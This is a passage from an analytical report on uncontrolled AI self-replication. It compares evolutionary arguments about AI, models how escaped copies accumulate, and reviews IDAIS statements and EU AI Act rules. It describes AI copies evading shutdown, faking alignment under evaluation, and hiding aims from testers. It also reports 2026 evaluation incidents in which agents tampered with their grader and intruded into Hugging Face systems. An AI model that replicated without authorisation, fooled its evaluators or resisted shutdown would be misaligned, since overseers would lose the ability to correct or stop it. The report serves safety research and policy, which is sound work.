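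The shared resources are real, but the conclusion also requires the population to keep growing until it takes a dangerous share of them. That depends on how quickly copies are removed and whether they can spread beyond poorly guarded machines. The fleet of hijacked TV boxes that Zhou and Freeman imagined would fall far short of such a share. The rabies comparison supports the point about intelligence but not the prediction of human extinction, since rabies has killed mammals for a very long time without replacing them.

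A more modest argument doesn't depend on such growth. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) warns that replicating agents could use excessive resources and disrupt other critical services, especially if they ignore quotas or instructions not to spread. In one of its test scenarios, an agent has an ordinary reason to replicate because it must balance the load on a service while an automatic process keeps shutting down parts of that service to recover resources. If such an agent's first copy took over a processor that a hospital used to read scans, that copy alone could do serious harm.

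### Nobody answers for the later descendants

Suppose the copies that the coding agent's helper started on a customer's account make more copies elsewhere, and a tenth-generation copy deletes a stranger's files. The company never approved that copy, the customer didn't know it existed, and the owner of the machine it ran on is also a victim. A court might still hold the company responsible, but the company couldn't correct or stop that copy.

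*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "shadow population" for agents that an organisation believes it has shut down but that continue to consume resources and take actions. Nobody oversees these agents any longer, but their actions are still attributable to the organisation that first deployed them. In an open environment that spans many organisations, no one has the authority to enforce a shutdown everywhere. The organisation can limit the danger beforehand by capping the number of agents and their total spending, but these caps do little once the population is beyond its reach.

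The company's tests also apply only to the version it examined, and a descendant may have different notes, tools or instructions. If each generation has a 2 per cent chance of a change that disables an important safeguard, the chance of at least one such change over 20 generations is 33 per cent. Müller and colleagues argue that even when people control the breeding, testers can miss rare catastrophic failures because they have to judge complex systems by their outward behaviour. Uncontrolled descendants don't undergo these tests.

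Rana and Singh therefore want assessors to ask "Can this system become a lineage?" as well as how capable it is. They point out that deception becomes more serious if deceptive variants can persist, combine with others and spread between deployments. If descendants inherit a chatbot's fault, withdrawing that chatbot no longer ends the fault, which may outlast every system that the operator knows about.

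### Hendrycks and the market for agents

The best-known evolutionary argument about AI, in Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), begins with companies and armies competing to use the most effective agents, rather than with escaped copies. Hendrycks argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition weakens safety measures, and that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. He concludes that the most influential agents will probably be selfish, meaning that they spread their own information at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to.

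Hendrycks thinks AI development easily meets Lewontin's conditions. Agents differ, developers build new ones from old ones or imitate successful rivals, and some agents spread more widely than others. He imagines one agent that must never break the law and another that only has to avoid getting caught. The second has more options, so it will do better whenever an undetected crime is profitable. Similarly, a company can more easily switch off an agent that works in isolation than one that is built into all its daily operations, so the second is more likely to persist.

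Most of this could happen while people still make and run every copy. Hendrycks's argument therefore covers controlled processes too, so it is broader than the case against uncontrolled replication but also more open to challenge. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that people select AI systems for usefulness, which favours submissive systems that flatter their users, and that nothing in the selection or training would make them want power. Customers tend to drop a product that cheats them, but Hendrycks in effect replies that a system can also succeed by only appearing useful.

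The objection is much weaker against uncontrolled replication. A copy on a stolen server has no users to satisfy, so selection will favour whatever helps it stay there and spread. Copies that sold their work to pay for computing would still need to be useful, but only as far as their customers could judge.

Hendrycks's definition of selfishness is also very broad, and often covers an AI system that takes over a person's job, even if the system has no aims of its own. His conclusion that selfish agents will spread is therefore easier to accept than his claim that they could be catastrophic. The second claim depends heavily on the further premise that AI systems will become more intelligent than people and able to anticipate attempts to stop them.

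### How far does the precautionary principle go?

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, are more concerned with the change in who controls reproduction. They expect cheating and deception in open environments, and they also argue that AI systems able to evolve could begin a new major transition in the history of life. They expect this evolution to be faster than biological evolution because AI systems can pass on what they learn and design their own improvements rather than wait for useful random mutations.

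They also doubt that controlled breeding of AI systems would stay controlled. Farmers bred animals for traits that left people in charge of reproduction, and over thousands of years the animals became easier to manage. AI developers select for cognitive ability, which may make systems better at deceiving people and escaping. The contrast is a persuasive warning, but developers can also select for obedience and reject capable systems that fail safety tests. They would lose this option if systems replicated without human control.

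Müller and colleagues, in their reply to Boudry, add an argument that doesn't require agreement about how likely any of this is. They cite the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which people should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Since expert opinion on AI includes the possible collapse of human society, they conclude that the only acceptable course is to plan for the worst outcome within that range of opinion.

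This goes well beyond the declaration, which refers to cost-effective measures and doesn't require people to act as though the worst prediction were true. A worst-case rule can also contradict itself, since it would favour drastic shutdowns because a replicator might be catastrophic and forbid them because the shutdowns might be too.

The more modest Rio wording is enough to justify a ban on uncontrolled replication. Such a ban would be a small burden, because a company that wants more copies can authorise them and pay for the machines. The possible damage may be irreversible, and prevention is much easier before the first escape than afterwards. The principle gives weaker support to a ban on all evolutionary methods in AI, because people would lose the useful results of controlled searches.

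Müller and colleagues similarly write that scientists already knew before COVID-19 how animal diseases could reach people, and that stricter regulation could have constrained those routes. They concede that the virus had evolved in animals before it infected people, whereas AI systems may only be at an early stage.

Some of their evidence for urgency is less convincing. They cite Palisade's results as unauthorised self-copying, but the researchers had told the agents to copy themselves. They also stress that their intuition agrees with Hendrycks's, but this is not independent evidence because their work draws on his argument.

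### Ordinary malware and the cost of hosting

One objection is that weak replicators would differ little from ordinary malware. Computer worms have no central off switch either, and Air and colleagues themselves call self-propagating malware a routine part of the threat landscape.

Comparing self-replicating AI to a computer worm is fair for systems that only exploit a few known weaknesses, and it gives good reason to expect a security problem rather than the end of civilisation. But people don't consider ordinary worms acceptable either, and administrators remove them without needing evidence that they could destroy humanity. The comparison also becomes less accurate as models improve. Patching a flaw stops a conventional worm that relies on it, but an AI agent may look for a different flaw or work out how to use an unfamiliar device.

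Hosting costs are a better objection to the argument from growth. According to Air and colleagues, a cloud machine that can run Qwen3.6-27B costs 1 to 2 dollars an hour, and one for Qwen3.5-122B costs 5 to 8 dollars. At 1.50 dollars an hour, one copy of the smaller model would cost 36 dollars a day. A copy that earned 30 dollars a day would run out of money, while one that earned 60 would save 24 a day and need 45 days to cover a month's rent for a second copy.

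METR's 2024 analysis of rogue replication concerns agents that could overcome this obstacle. As Air and colleagues summarise it, METR treated agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. An agent needs both abilities, because it can't grow without a source of computing, and if it can't hide, it can run only as long as its host tolerates it. METR's 2023 paper had already counted cybercrime and freelance work among the ways such an agent might make money. METR did not require the agent to steal its own weights, since a developer might publish them or a person might supply them.

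Replicating AIs could avoid paying for computing by stealing it, but the theft would give the machines' owners a reason to investigate. Either way, a larger population is harder to hide, because it has to sell more work, buy more computing or break into more machines. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* suggests that cloud providers, financial services and online job platforms could verify customers' identities or require proof that customers are human. These checks would make it much harder for AIs to obtain legitimate hosting, but would not stop them from using hijacked household devices.

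Costs may therefore keep early replicators few and short-lived, but the arguments about shutdown and responsibility apply even to a small population. Costs also provide less protection each time a capable model becomes cheaper to run.

### Would succession by AI be welcome?

A different objection is that people shouldn't try so hard to stay in charge. Hendrycks quotes several prominent figures who seem to welcome, or at least accept, a future in which AI succeeds humanity. The physicist Max Tegmark described the position of Google's co-founder Larry Page as "digital utopianism", the view that digital life is the next desirable step in cosmic evolution and that the outcome will almost certainly be good if people let it be free. Jürgen Schmidhuber said that humans would not remain "the crown of creation", but found beauty in being a small part of the universe's progress towards greater complexity.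 The AI scientist Richard Sutton expected superhuman AI to be "beyond good and bad".

Hendrycks replies that these thinkers seem to confuse evolution with progress. Evolution has also produced parasites, infanticide among lions and arms races that leave many species no better off. If AI systems can suffer, a world of competing replicators could be bad for them too. He adds that even someone who wants AI to colonise the universe should be willing to wait. He estimates that slower development would lose at most a few colonised galaxies a year, which is negligible compared with the risk that rushing would ruin the whole future.

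This reply is a strong argument against letting selection decide which AIs succeed humanity. It doesn't show that AI successors could never be worth having, and someone could reasonably value a future full of happy, wise machines. But uncontrolled replication doesn't select for happiness or wisdom, and selection for fast copying drove one of Hintze's populations to extinction. Anyone who wants AI to succeed humanity should care which systems do so, and would need a way to choose among them and stop the bad ones. They would also need to justify letting a few developers, or a copying program, make that choice for everyone else.

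### What if the copies behaved well?

Even if every copy on the customer's account repaired software competently, harmed nobody and had no wish to avoid shutdown, the argument about responsibility would still apply in full, because nobody would have authority over the copies. The argument about shutdown would also hold if their operators couldn't find them to send a command.

The modest argument about resources also holds, because even a copy that does excellent work uses someone else's processor and electricity. The claim that copies will take resources people need to survive depends much more on capability, since the copies would have to spread widely and keep people from taking those resources back. The copies wouldn't need bad aims, because a large number of them could cause shortages just by continuing with their tasks.

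AI models that can replicate repeatedly can grow in number without being hostile. If copies pass on their differences and attempts to remove them miss some, selection could gradually make later generations less well behaved. For example, copies that ignore shutdown commands because of a mistake in their notes will outlast the copies that obey. Good behaviour in the first copies is therefore weak evidence that later generations will behave well.

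The predictions of deliberate concealment, dormant clones and a struggle with people for control depend most on an agent's aims and capability together. The aims needn't be malicious. Air and colleagues point out that an agent with a long task does better if it survives, controls more resources and avoids shutdown, so training agents for longer tasks could encourage all three, though it is uncertain whether it will. A company can refuse to let its coding agent run on a stranger's account without settling that question.

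## Can a controlled process become an uncontrolled one?

A company that can stop every copy of its coding agent today might not be able to stop version 50. Each version inherits from the one before, and the company keeps the versions that score best. Boudry and Friederich argue that this kind of selection need not produce systems that resist control, because people do the selecting. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that it could, because of the trait developers select for. Both sides reason from evolutionary biology and think that AI systems reproducing without human supervision would be dangerous.

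### More and less Darwinian processes

Hendrycks applied Lewontin's three conditions to AI development and concluded that selfish agents would probably spread. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that dog breeding meets the same conditions. They therefore rely on a more detailed framework from Godfrey-Smith's book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), in which a process can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions:

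- Fidelity of copying: offspring must resemble their parents closely enough for useful traits to last, but not perfectly. Most computer viruses copy themselves without any variation, so they are only marginal cases.
- Smoothness of the fitness landscape: on a smooth landscape, small changes have small effects, and a population can improve step by step. Hintze's self-copying program had a very rugged one, since almost any random change broke it.
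- Dependence on an individual's own traits: if some copies of the coding agent multiply only because they happened to start on idle servers, selection has nothing useful to work on.
- Reproductive specialisation: most animals have separate cells for reproduction, while slime moulds have no clear division of this kind.

Populations that score high on all of these are paradigm cases of natural selection, and many real populations are somewhere in between. Boudry and Friederich place AI development some way from the paradigm. Engineers borrow ideas from rival companies, so lines of descent mix, whereas in the paradigm case individuals inherit only from their parents. Engineers also make large planned changes, while biological evolution mostly proceeds in small steps.

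Boudry and Friederich care most about how far intelligent agents direct the process. These agents can choose which changes to try or which results to keep, and the second choice has more influence. Even if a program alters the coding agent at random, the person who picks which versions to keep decides what the process favours.

This is a good answer to the claim that Lewontin's conditions alone predict selfishness, but a less Darwinian process isn't necessarily safer. Escaped agents that deliberately improved their own notes would be less Darwinian than bacteria, whose mutations are mostly random, and could therefore adapt much faster.

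### Domestication and its limits

Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by that standard, because most choose their own mates. Animals that escape and breed freely have gone feral.

Boudry and Friederich's main example is dogs. Breeders have selected many breeds for obedience and low aggression, and they either kill dogs that attack people or prevent those dogs from breeding. Variation, heredity and unequal reproduction are all present, yet the resulting dogs are close to the opposite of selfish. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks uses a broad definition of natural selection to show that AI development qualifies, then draws a conclusion that holds only when no one is doing the selecting. Hendrycks sets aside the difference between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical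 importance in biology. They reply that the difference is decisive for predicting how AI systems will behave.

By that standard, AI systems are still domesticated, because people decide which ones to develop, approve and release. GPT-4, for example, didn't produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making altered copies of itself. Automated searches are also domesticated, because people can start, stop or change them.

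"Domesticated" AI can still be dangerous, as Boudry and Friederich acknowledge. They claim only that breeders tend to get what they select for. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for lethality while keeping full control of their reproduction.

Competition may lead AI companies to select for profit at the expense of safety. Boudry and Friederich answer this objection with the history of aviation, where companies compete but safety has improved greatly because passengers and regulators demanded it. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 revealed serious security failures at Pan Am, costly legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, despite early predictions that competition would erode its standards.

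Boudry and Friederich accept that AI differs from both industries in two ways. Regulators of a nuclear reactor can focus on known failures, such as a loss of coolant, but a general-purpose AI system could cause harm in too many ways to list. Engineers also understand reactors far better than they understand large models. Boudry and Friederich reply to the second point that for most of history breeders shaped their animals and crops without knowing anything about genes, though they admit that this sometimes went wrong, as when new potato varieties turned out to be poisonous.

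The potato example supports the other side at least as well. Nobody was selecting for poison, and the breeders' choices didn't prevent it. However, a farmer can stop planting a bad potato because it does nothing to stay in use, while an AI system might act to stay in use.

### Milk yield and intelligence

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that the cognitive ability AI developers select for may weaken people's control. The traits farmers breed for don't have this effect, since a cow that gives more milk is no better at opening gates. An illustration from their paper, which the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reproduces, therefore separates traits linked to controllability from unlinked ones.

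Suppose that among variants of the coding agent, skill at repairing software and skill at evading permission checks both follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.5. If the company picks variants whose repair skill is two standard deviations above average, their evasion skill will be, on average, one standard deviation above average, although nobody selected for it. If successors inherit both skills, evasion skill will keep improving over later rounds of selection. If the correlation were zero, as it is for milk yield and opening gates, selecting for repair skill would not change evasion skill.

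This argument about ability is strong, but it doesn't show that a system will want to evade control. The company can reject any variant that tries, just as dog breeders reject dogs that bite. Doing so may reduce performance, and Müller and colleagues add that this trade-off between usefulness and controllability makes the risk worse. A company that always chose the more useful variant would gradually give up its main advantage over a potato breeder, knowing what to look for.

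To reject bad variants, people also have to notice them. An intelligent system that understood how people were selecting it could hide its aims until nobody was testing it. Boudry and Friederich call this objection nearly circular, because a system would hide selfish aims only if it already had some. They argue that natural selection could produce such deception only if the deception built up over many generations, each slightly more selfish than the last, while designers failed to respond. They know of no convincing reason to expect this.

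Boudry and Friederich are right that hidden aims need an origin, but training could produce such aims in a single model, without selection over many generations. The experiments on narrow fine-tuning show that training can change behaviour in ways nobody asked for. Boudry and Friederich don't deny this, but they leave such cases out because their subject is the evolutionary argument. A company with a deceptive model would have much the same problem whether the deception came from training or from selection.

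A more basic problem, which Müller and colleagues point out, is that behavioural tests can miss rare catastrophic failures, and selection can't remove a fault that never shows up in testing.

Harris gives a related reason not to judge a lineage by its current members. In his model, long-run success depends on what he calls the lineage exponent, roughly the average growth factor of a system's whole line of descendants. Suppose two lines each start with one system. The first doubles every generation, while the second stays at one for the first generation and then triples every generation. The first line leads by four to three after two generations, but after ten it has 1,024 members and the second has 19,683. A company that approved systems based on their own performance could therefore be choosing between lineages without knowing it.

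### The exchange in July 2026

Boudry took up the dispute again in "Domesticated, not feral", a letter to the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). In *What Does AI Want?*, he describes the letter as a condensed version of an earlier essay. That essay, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, goes through techniques that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had presented as examples of AI evolution. These techniques repeatedly vary and select prompts or whole models. Boudry counts them as domesticated evolution because people define the benchmarks and control reproduction at every stage.

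The letter's main claim, as Müller and colleagues quote it, is that their "assessment of how close we are to a dangerous Darwinian regime" is overstated. They partly concede this in their reply of 2 July, writing that current demonstrations of self-copying are "not yet a consequence of evolution", but that these abilities make possible a transition to evolution outside human control.

They also describe how breeding could lead to that transition. Boudry proposed that deception could emerge from training rather than from evolution. Müller and colleagues reply that the origin of the deception makes little difference. A deceptive system that can also act in the world gains leverage over people. It could use that leverage to obtain further capabilities, including the ability to replicate with heritable variation, so natural selection would begin only after control had failed.

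This reply changes the question. Boudry and Friederich's paper is mainly about whether natural selection will make AI systems selfish while people still control their reproduction, and they have the better argument on that point. Müller and colleagues also ask whether people will keep that control. Evidence from dogs and cattle has little bearing on this, because no farm animal could understand the farmer's plans. Domestication accurately describes AI development today, but that doesn't guarantee that people will stay in control.

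### What evidence would decide between them

The most useful evidence would come from following one lineage of AI systems over many generations of human selection. Researchers would keep every version and measure its general ability, how often it gets past a fixed set of controls when told to try, and how often it tries without being told to.

If the second measure rose with general ability while the third stayed near zero, Boudry and Friederich would look right. The systems would be increasingly able to escape, but selection by people would be keeping them from trying. If unprompted attempts rose steadily even though developers rejected every version they caught making one, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's view would have much stronger support. A sudden jump in one version would suggest a fault in training, which could be just as dangerous but wouldn't support an evolutionary explanation.

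The evidence so far slightly favours Boudry and Friederich. AISI saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, while models' measured ability to replicate rose. But other experiments produced attempts when the situation gave models a reason to replicate, and a system that hid its aims would look the same as one that had none. Researchers would therefore have to include versions with known hidden faults in their tests to find out how many the tests miss.

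It would also help to know how much usefulness developers lose when they require controllability. If they lose little, companies can select for both usefulness and controllability, as breeders of working dogs do. If they lose a lot, competition will push companies to accept less control.

To show that evolution has begun outside human control, researchers would have to find copies that nobody authorised and establish that these copies inherit differences that affect how many descendants they leave. An experiment in which researchers tell an agent to copy itself shows none of this, even if the copying succeeds.

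### Does good behaviour last after control ends?

Suppose people breed well-behaved AI systems for years and then lose or give up control of their reproduction. Boudry and Friederich say that intelligent systems might then plan their own development, choosing which traits to keep by explicit criteria, instead of evolving blindly. That is possible, but it gives people little protection, since the criteria would be the systems' own.

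Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, examine what happens if the systems do no such planning. In their model, an AI instance can spend all its resources on replicating, or it can spend a share c of them on something useful for people, which Lo and Zhao call aligned behaviour. Each lineage inherits a tendency towards one behaviour or the other. Aligned behaviour always leaves an instance with fewer resources for replicating, so it survives only if people give something back to the systems that help them.

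People can do this after a breakdown. Instances in a lineage share weights and infrastructure, so a single failure can hit all of them at once. If people repair the helpful ones first, being helpful works like insurance, with a cost in normal times and a benefit after a disaster. When repair is all that people offer, selection favours an aligned share of

q = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + g)/(2s − 1),

where p is the chance of a shared failure in each generation, s is how accurately people direct their help (1 is perfect and 0.5 is random), and g is the systems' ability to repair themselves compared with people's ability to repair them. If the formula gives a negative number, the share is zero, and it can't exceed 1.

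If the chance of failure is 2 per cent and the cost is 10 per cent, selection favours aligned behaviour 20 per cent of the time when people target their help perfectly and the systems do not repair themselves. That share falls to about 15 per cent if people direct their help correctly 95 per cent of the time, and to zero if their accuracy is below about 86 per cent. Even with perfect targeting, it falls to zero once the systems can repair themselves about a fifth as well as people can. Growth in the AI population can have the same effect without any new technology, because more instances have to share the same amount of human help.

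Before control ends, people can also restrict the replication of systems they judge to be self-directed, which can make alignment the most successful strategy for a time. However, Lo and Zhao find that once the restrictions end, the population moves towards whatever tendency the new conditions favour, regardless of the mix people had established. If those conditions favour a complete lack of alignment, the least aligned type still present takes over.

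How quickly self-directed systems displace aligned ones depends heavily on how much of a system's resources alignment uses. Suppose people no longer help one type more than the other, and alignment uses 5 per cent of a system's resources. After 50 AI generations, the ratio of fully aligned to self-directed systems would fall to about 8 per cent of its starting value (0.95⁵⁰). If alignment used 1 per cent of resources, the ratio would fall to about 61 per cent, and at 0.1 per cent, to about 95 per cent. Aligned behaviour that uses almost no resources could therefore last a long time, which is a reason to reduce the resources it needs.

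Decline can also be slow if people continue to favour helpful systems, so a check soon after control ends may find very little wrong. In three sets of simulations, the average share of aligned systems was still at least 87 per cent after 50 AI generations, although it was heading for 48, 38 and 20 per cent. The median time to get close to those levels ranged from 600 to 2,200 generations.

Stricter control beforehand doesn't always help. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, evaluators misjudge a tenth of systems. Genuine alignment reduces a system's offspring by 10 per cent, faking it by 15 per cent, and replicating outside human channels by 20 per cent. Systems that evaluators judge self-directed lose a further share of their offspring as a penalty. Genuine alignment wins only if this penalty is between about 12 and 56 per cent. Below that range, openly self-directed systems do better. Above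 it, fakers do better, because genuinely aligned systems are still sometimes penalised by mistake, while successful fakers avoid the penalty. If the reductions for faking and escape were swapped, penalties above 56 per cent would favour escape. Better evaluation widens the range in which genuine alignment wins. In this example, increasing the reduction for faking also widens it, but increasing only the reduction for escape changes nothing, because the smaller of the two sets the upper limit.

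These results depend on simple assumptions. Instances don't plan, and by default they choose their actions independently. The effects on people come from an assumed formula rather than a model of an economy. Lo and Zhao say that the important quantities are hard to estimate and that their thresholds are theoretical conditions, not forecasts. The model also assumes a fairly mild loss of control, in which people can still identify helpful systems and repair them. People would neither repair nor reward copies hidden on hijacked machines, so in the model alignment would be only a disadvantage for those copies.

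### How small leaks add up

People can also lose control of part of a population while the rest remains fully authorised. Suppose a company runs 1,000 authorised copies of its coding agent. In each generation, one copy (0.1 per cent) escapes and the company replaces it. Defenders remove escaped copies fast enough that each leaves only 0.8 copies on average in the next generation. Without new escapes, the escaped population would die out.

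But there is a new arrival in every generation. If U is the average number of escaped copies,

Uₜ₊₁ = 0.8 Uₜ + 1.

The number of escaped copies settles at 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5, where removals balance arrivals. The company never gets rid of them entirely, but the problem stays small.

Now suppose the business does well, and the authorised population grows by 10 per cent a generation. The leak rate is still 0.1 per cent, but the number of escapes grows with the population. Starting from no escaped copies,

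Uₜ = (1.1ᵗ − 0.8ᵗ)/0.3,

which increases without limit.

| Generation | Escaped copies, 1,000 authorised | Authorised copies, growing 10% | Escaped copies, growing 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 | 2,594 | 8 |
| 20 | 4.9 | 6,727 | 22 |
| 50 | 5.0 | 117,391 | 391 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 13.8 million | 45,935 |

In *Evolutionary AI Control*, Cadotte (2026) proves in general that escaped copies can increase without limit even when each leaves fewer than one successor on average, if a growing authorised population keeps supplying more.

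The company could easily overlook this growth. In the constant case there is one escaped copy for every 200 authorised ones, while in the growing case the ratio approaches one for every 300. A manager who tracked only the percentage would think the growing company had better containment, even though by generation 100 it has more than 9,000 times as many escaped copies.

Removing copies faster slows the growth but doesn't stop it. If each escaped copy left 0.4 successors instead of 0.8, the number at generation 50 would be 168 instead of 391, but it would still grow by 10 per cent a generation. To keep the number of escapes constant, the company has to lower the leak rate by about 9 per cent each generation. By generation 50, it could let no more than one authorised copy in 117,000 escape. A safeguard that was good enough for a small trial may therefore be inadequate for a large product, even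 if it works as well as before.

The average leak rate may also rise without any individual agent becoming more likely to escape. Suppose that 1 per cent of the authorised copies inherit a setting that makes them start helpers more readily. Their number grows by 20 per cent a generation instead of 10, and 1 per cent of them escape instead of 0.1 per cent. The average leak rate starts at about 0.11 per cent. After 50 generations, the faster-growing variant makes up 44 per cent of the population, and the average leak rate is about 0.5 per cent. Cadotte treats this as a way for a safety guarantee to expire, because a company could test every variant and still miss the change in their proportions.

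The arithmetic above uses invented rates, and nobody has measured a real leak rate for replicating agents. It also leaves out adaptation among the escaped copies, which would make the problem worse, and the limited supply of machines they could run on, which would eventually slow their replication.

### Boundaries that failed in 2026

Incidents in 2026 provide some evidence about how well real boundaries hold. Lo and Zhao describe a capability evaluation at OpenAI in which roughly 1,200 agents devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 of the agents took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face's production systems. The incidents Anthropic disclosed also began in evaluations.

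None of these incidents was shown to be replication, and no report suggests that the agents were evolving. The incidents are evidence that a test's containment can fail when people expect it to hold.

The incidents matter to the dispute about domestication because people had set the tasks and started the agents, yet the boundary failed without many generations of selection for selfishness. Boudry and Friederich allow for something like this when they warn that human error might release AI systems into a feral state. Given these incidents, that exception seems to deserve more attention than they gave it.

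The OpenAI case also shows a weakness in the leakage example, which assumes that copies escape one at a time. Agents that share a model, a harness and a task may all find the same gap at once, especially if they can communicate. If 700 copies escaped together and each left an average of 0.8 successors, it would take 30 generations for the expected number of copies to fall below one, even if no more escaped. A company that had prepared for one escape per generation would probably not have enough staff to deal with 700 in one day.

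## Where do laws and company policies draw the line?

Suppose the coding agent passes a replication test in January, starts an unauthorised copy of itself in March, and that copy deletes a stranger's files in May. A law or company policy could require someone to act in response to the capability shown in January, the act in March or the harm in May. The main texts choose different points and differ in which of the four classes they cover.

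### Two declarations by scientists

Principle 22 of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) calls for "strict safety and control measures" for AI systems designed to improve or replicate themselves in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or quantity. It allows such systems as long as people control them. Its main weakness is that it covers only systems "designed" to do this. The Qwen model that spread across four computers in Palisade's test was a general-purpose model, and only the harness around it was built for replication.

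The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which bring together Western and Chinese scientists, went further at a meeting in Beijing in March 2024. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*. They wrote in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that an AI system should not "be able to" copy or improve itself without "explicit human approval and assistance". This limit covers both exact copies and new AI systems of similar or greater ability.

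The statement's limits depend on how people read three of its phrases. If "be able to" refers to a model's skill, several open-weight models already violate the statement, even if they never copy themselves unprompted. If it refers to what a system can do in its environment, a sandbox and a locked account may be enough to comply.

Requiring "approval and assistance" is stricter than requiring approval alone. A company can approve an agent starting up to 20 helpers, or a search testing 200 variants overnight, without assisting with each helper or variant. Read literally, the statement would rule out both, although people control them.

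The statement's phrase "similar or greater" leaves out weaker systems. In Anthropic's test on imitation household devices, GLM-5.2 installed a model about a ninetieth of its size. A model that small might be too weak to count as a new system under the statement, but it could still occupy someone else's machine.

The signatories say developers should show that their systems won't cross the line. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* adds that developers must show this to their national authorities. Neither statement is binding.

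### The EU's recital and Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act is binding, but it mentions replication in a recital, which explains the law's purpose and doesn't create duties by itself. The European Commission's *Recital 110* page lists risks from models "making copies of themselves" or training other models. The recital makes no exception for work that people have approved, so a model that helps train an authorised successor is also a possible source of risk.

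The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic arithmetic steps.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes how providers can meet this duty. Signing the Code is voluntary, and a provider may comply in another way. The Code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It lists self-replication, self-improvement and the autonomous creation of AI models among the possible causes.

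Several of the Code's measures would help a company authorise and recall its systems. Signatories agree to:

- keep a register of every device and location where they store unreleased weights, with alerts if anyone copies the weights to an unmanaged device;
- run models in sandboxes to make it harder for them to copy out their own weights;
- tell the EU's AI Office how a model helps to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, and how they plan to use AI to develop it over the next six months;
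- repeat the full risk assessment before releasing a deliberate change that seriously undermines their earlier case for the model's safety;
- report a serious security breach, including a model's removal of its own weights, within five days of learning of their model's involvement.

The last measure applies in response to an act, even if nobody has been hurt. But the Code leaves authorisation with the company, which sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. The AI Office doesn't have to approve the model before it goes on the market. It normally receives the company's report by then, but sometimes up to 15 business days later.

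Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties for these models with fines. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office had relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expected those discussions to intensify after August.

### When does changing a model make someone its provider?

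Anyone who alters an open-weight model could in principle become the provider of the result, with duties that include documenting it and having a copyright policy. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), this happens only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is

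M > C/3,

where M is the computing used for the modification and C is the computing used to train the original.

For many large language models, C is roughly 6 × P × D, where P is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. Suppose the company builds its coding agent on an open-weight model with 70 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens. Then

C ≈ 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

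and the threshold is a third of that, 2.1 × 10²⁴. Fine-tuning all the weights on a billion tokens takes about 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or one five-thousandth of the threshold. To cross it, the company would have to train on about 5 trillion tokens.

If the company neither knows C nor can estimate it, the Commission uses a fixed threshold instead, which is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other general-purpose model. For the model in the example, the threshold would fall to 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, and about 79 billion tokens would be enough to cross it. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* presents these fixed thresholds as if they were the general rule, which could make a modifier think it had become a provider when it hadn't.

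Even a modifier who crosses the threshold usually has to document only the modification, but the full systemic-risk duties apply if the original model had systemic risk. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission describes the threshold as high and expects most fine-tuning to stay below it. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

The test is easy to apply, but the amount of computing used to modify a model is a poor guide to how much its behaviour changes. Betley and colleagues made GPT-4o broadly misaligned by training it on 6,000 examples. If each example had 500 tokens, training the 70-billion-weight model on that many examples would take about 1.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than a millionth of the threshold. The Commission could still find that such a change significantly affected systemic risk, but a modifier who checked only the amount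 of computing would see no reason to consider that possibility.

Small changes can also add up. Suppose six companies modify the model in turn, each using a tenth of the computing used to train the original. Each stays well below the one-third threshold, but the total, including the original training, reaches about 1.01 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just above the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk. The guidelines don't make clear which of the six companies, if any, would then have the resulting duties.

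The cumulative count treats merging and distillation in opposite ways. Merging two models that each took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train produces a model that counts as 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, although the merging itself takes almost no compute. If someone instead trains a student model on a teacher model's answers, the teacher's training compute doesn't count, although the student may pick up the teacher's hidden traits.

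The rule is different for the original developer. The Commission treats everything the developer does to a model after its large initial training run begins as part of the same model's lifecycle. A version 3 trained from version 2's weights is legally the same model, even though it is a descendant in this report's sense. This keeps the developer responsible throughout, but a new version doesn't automatically count as a new model that needs its own approval.

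### US state laws and company policies

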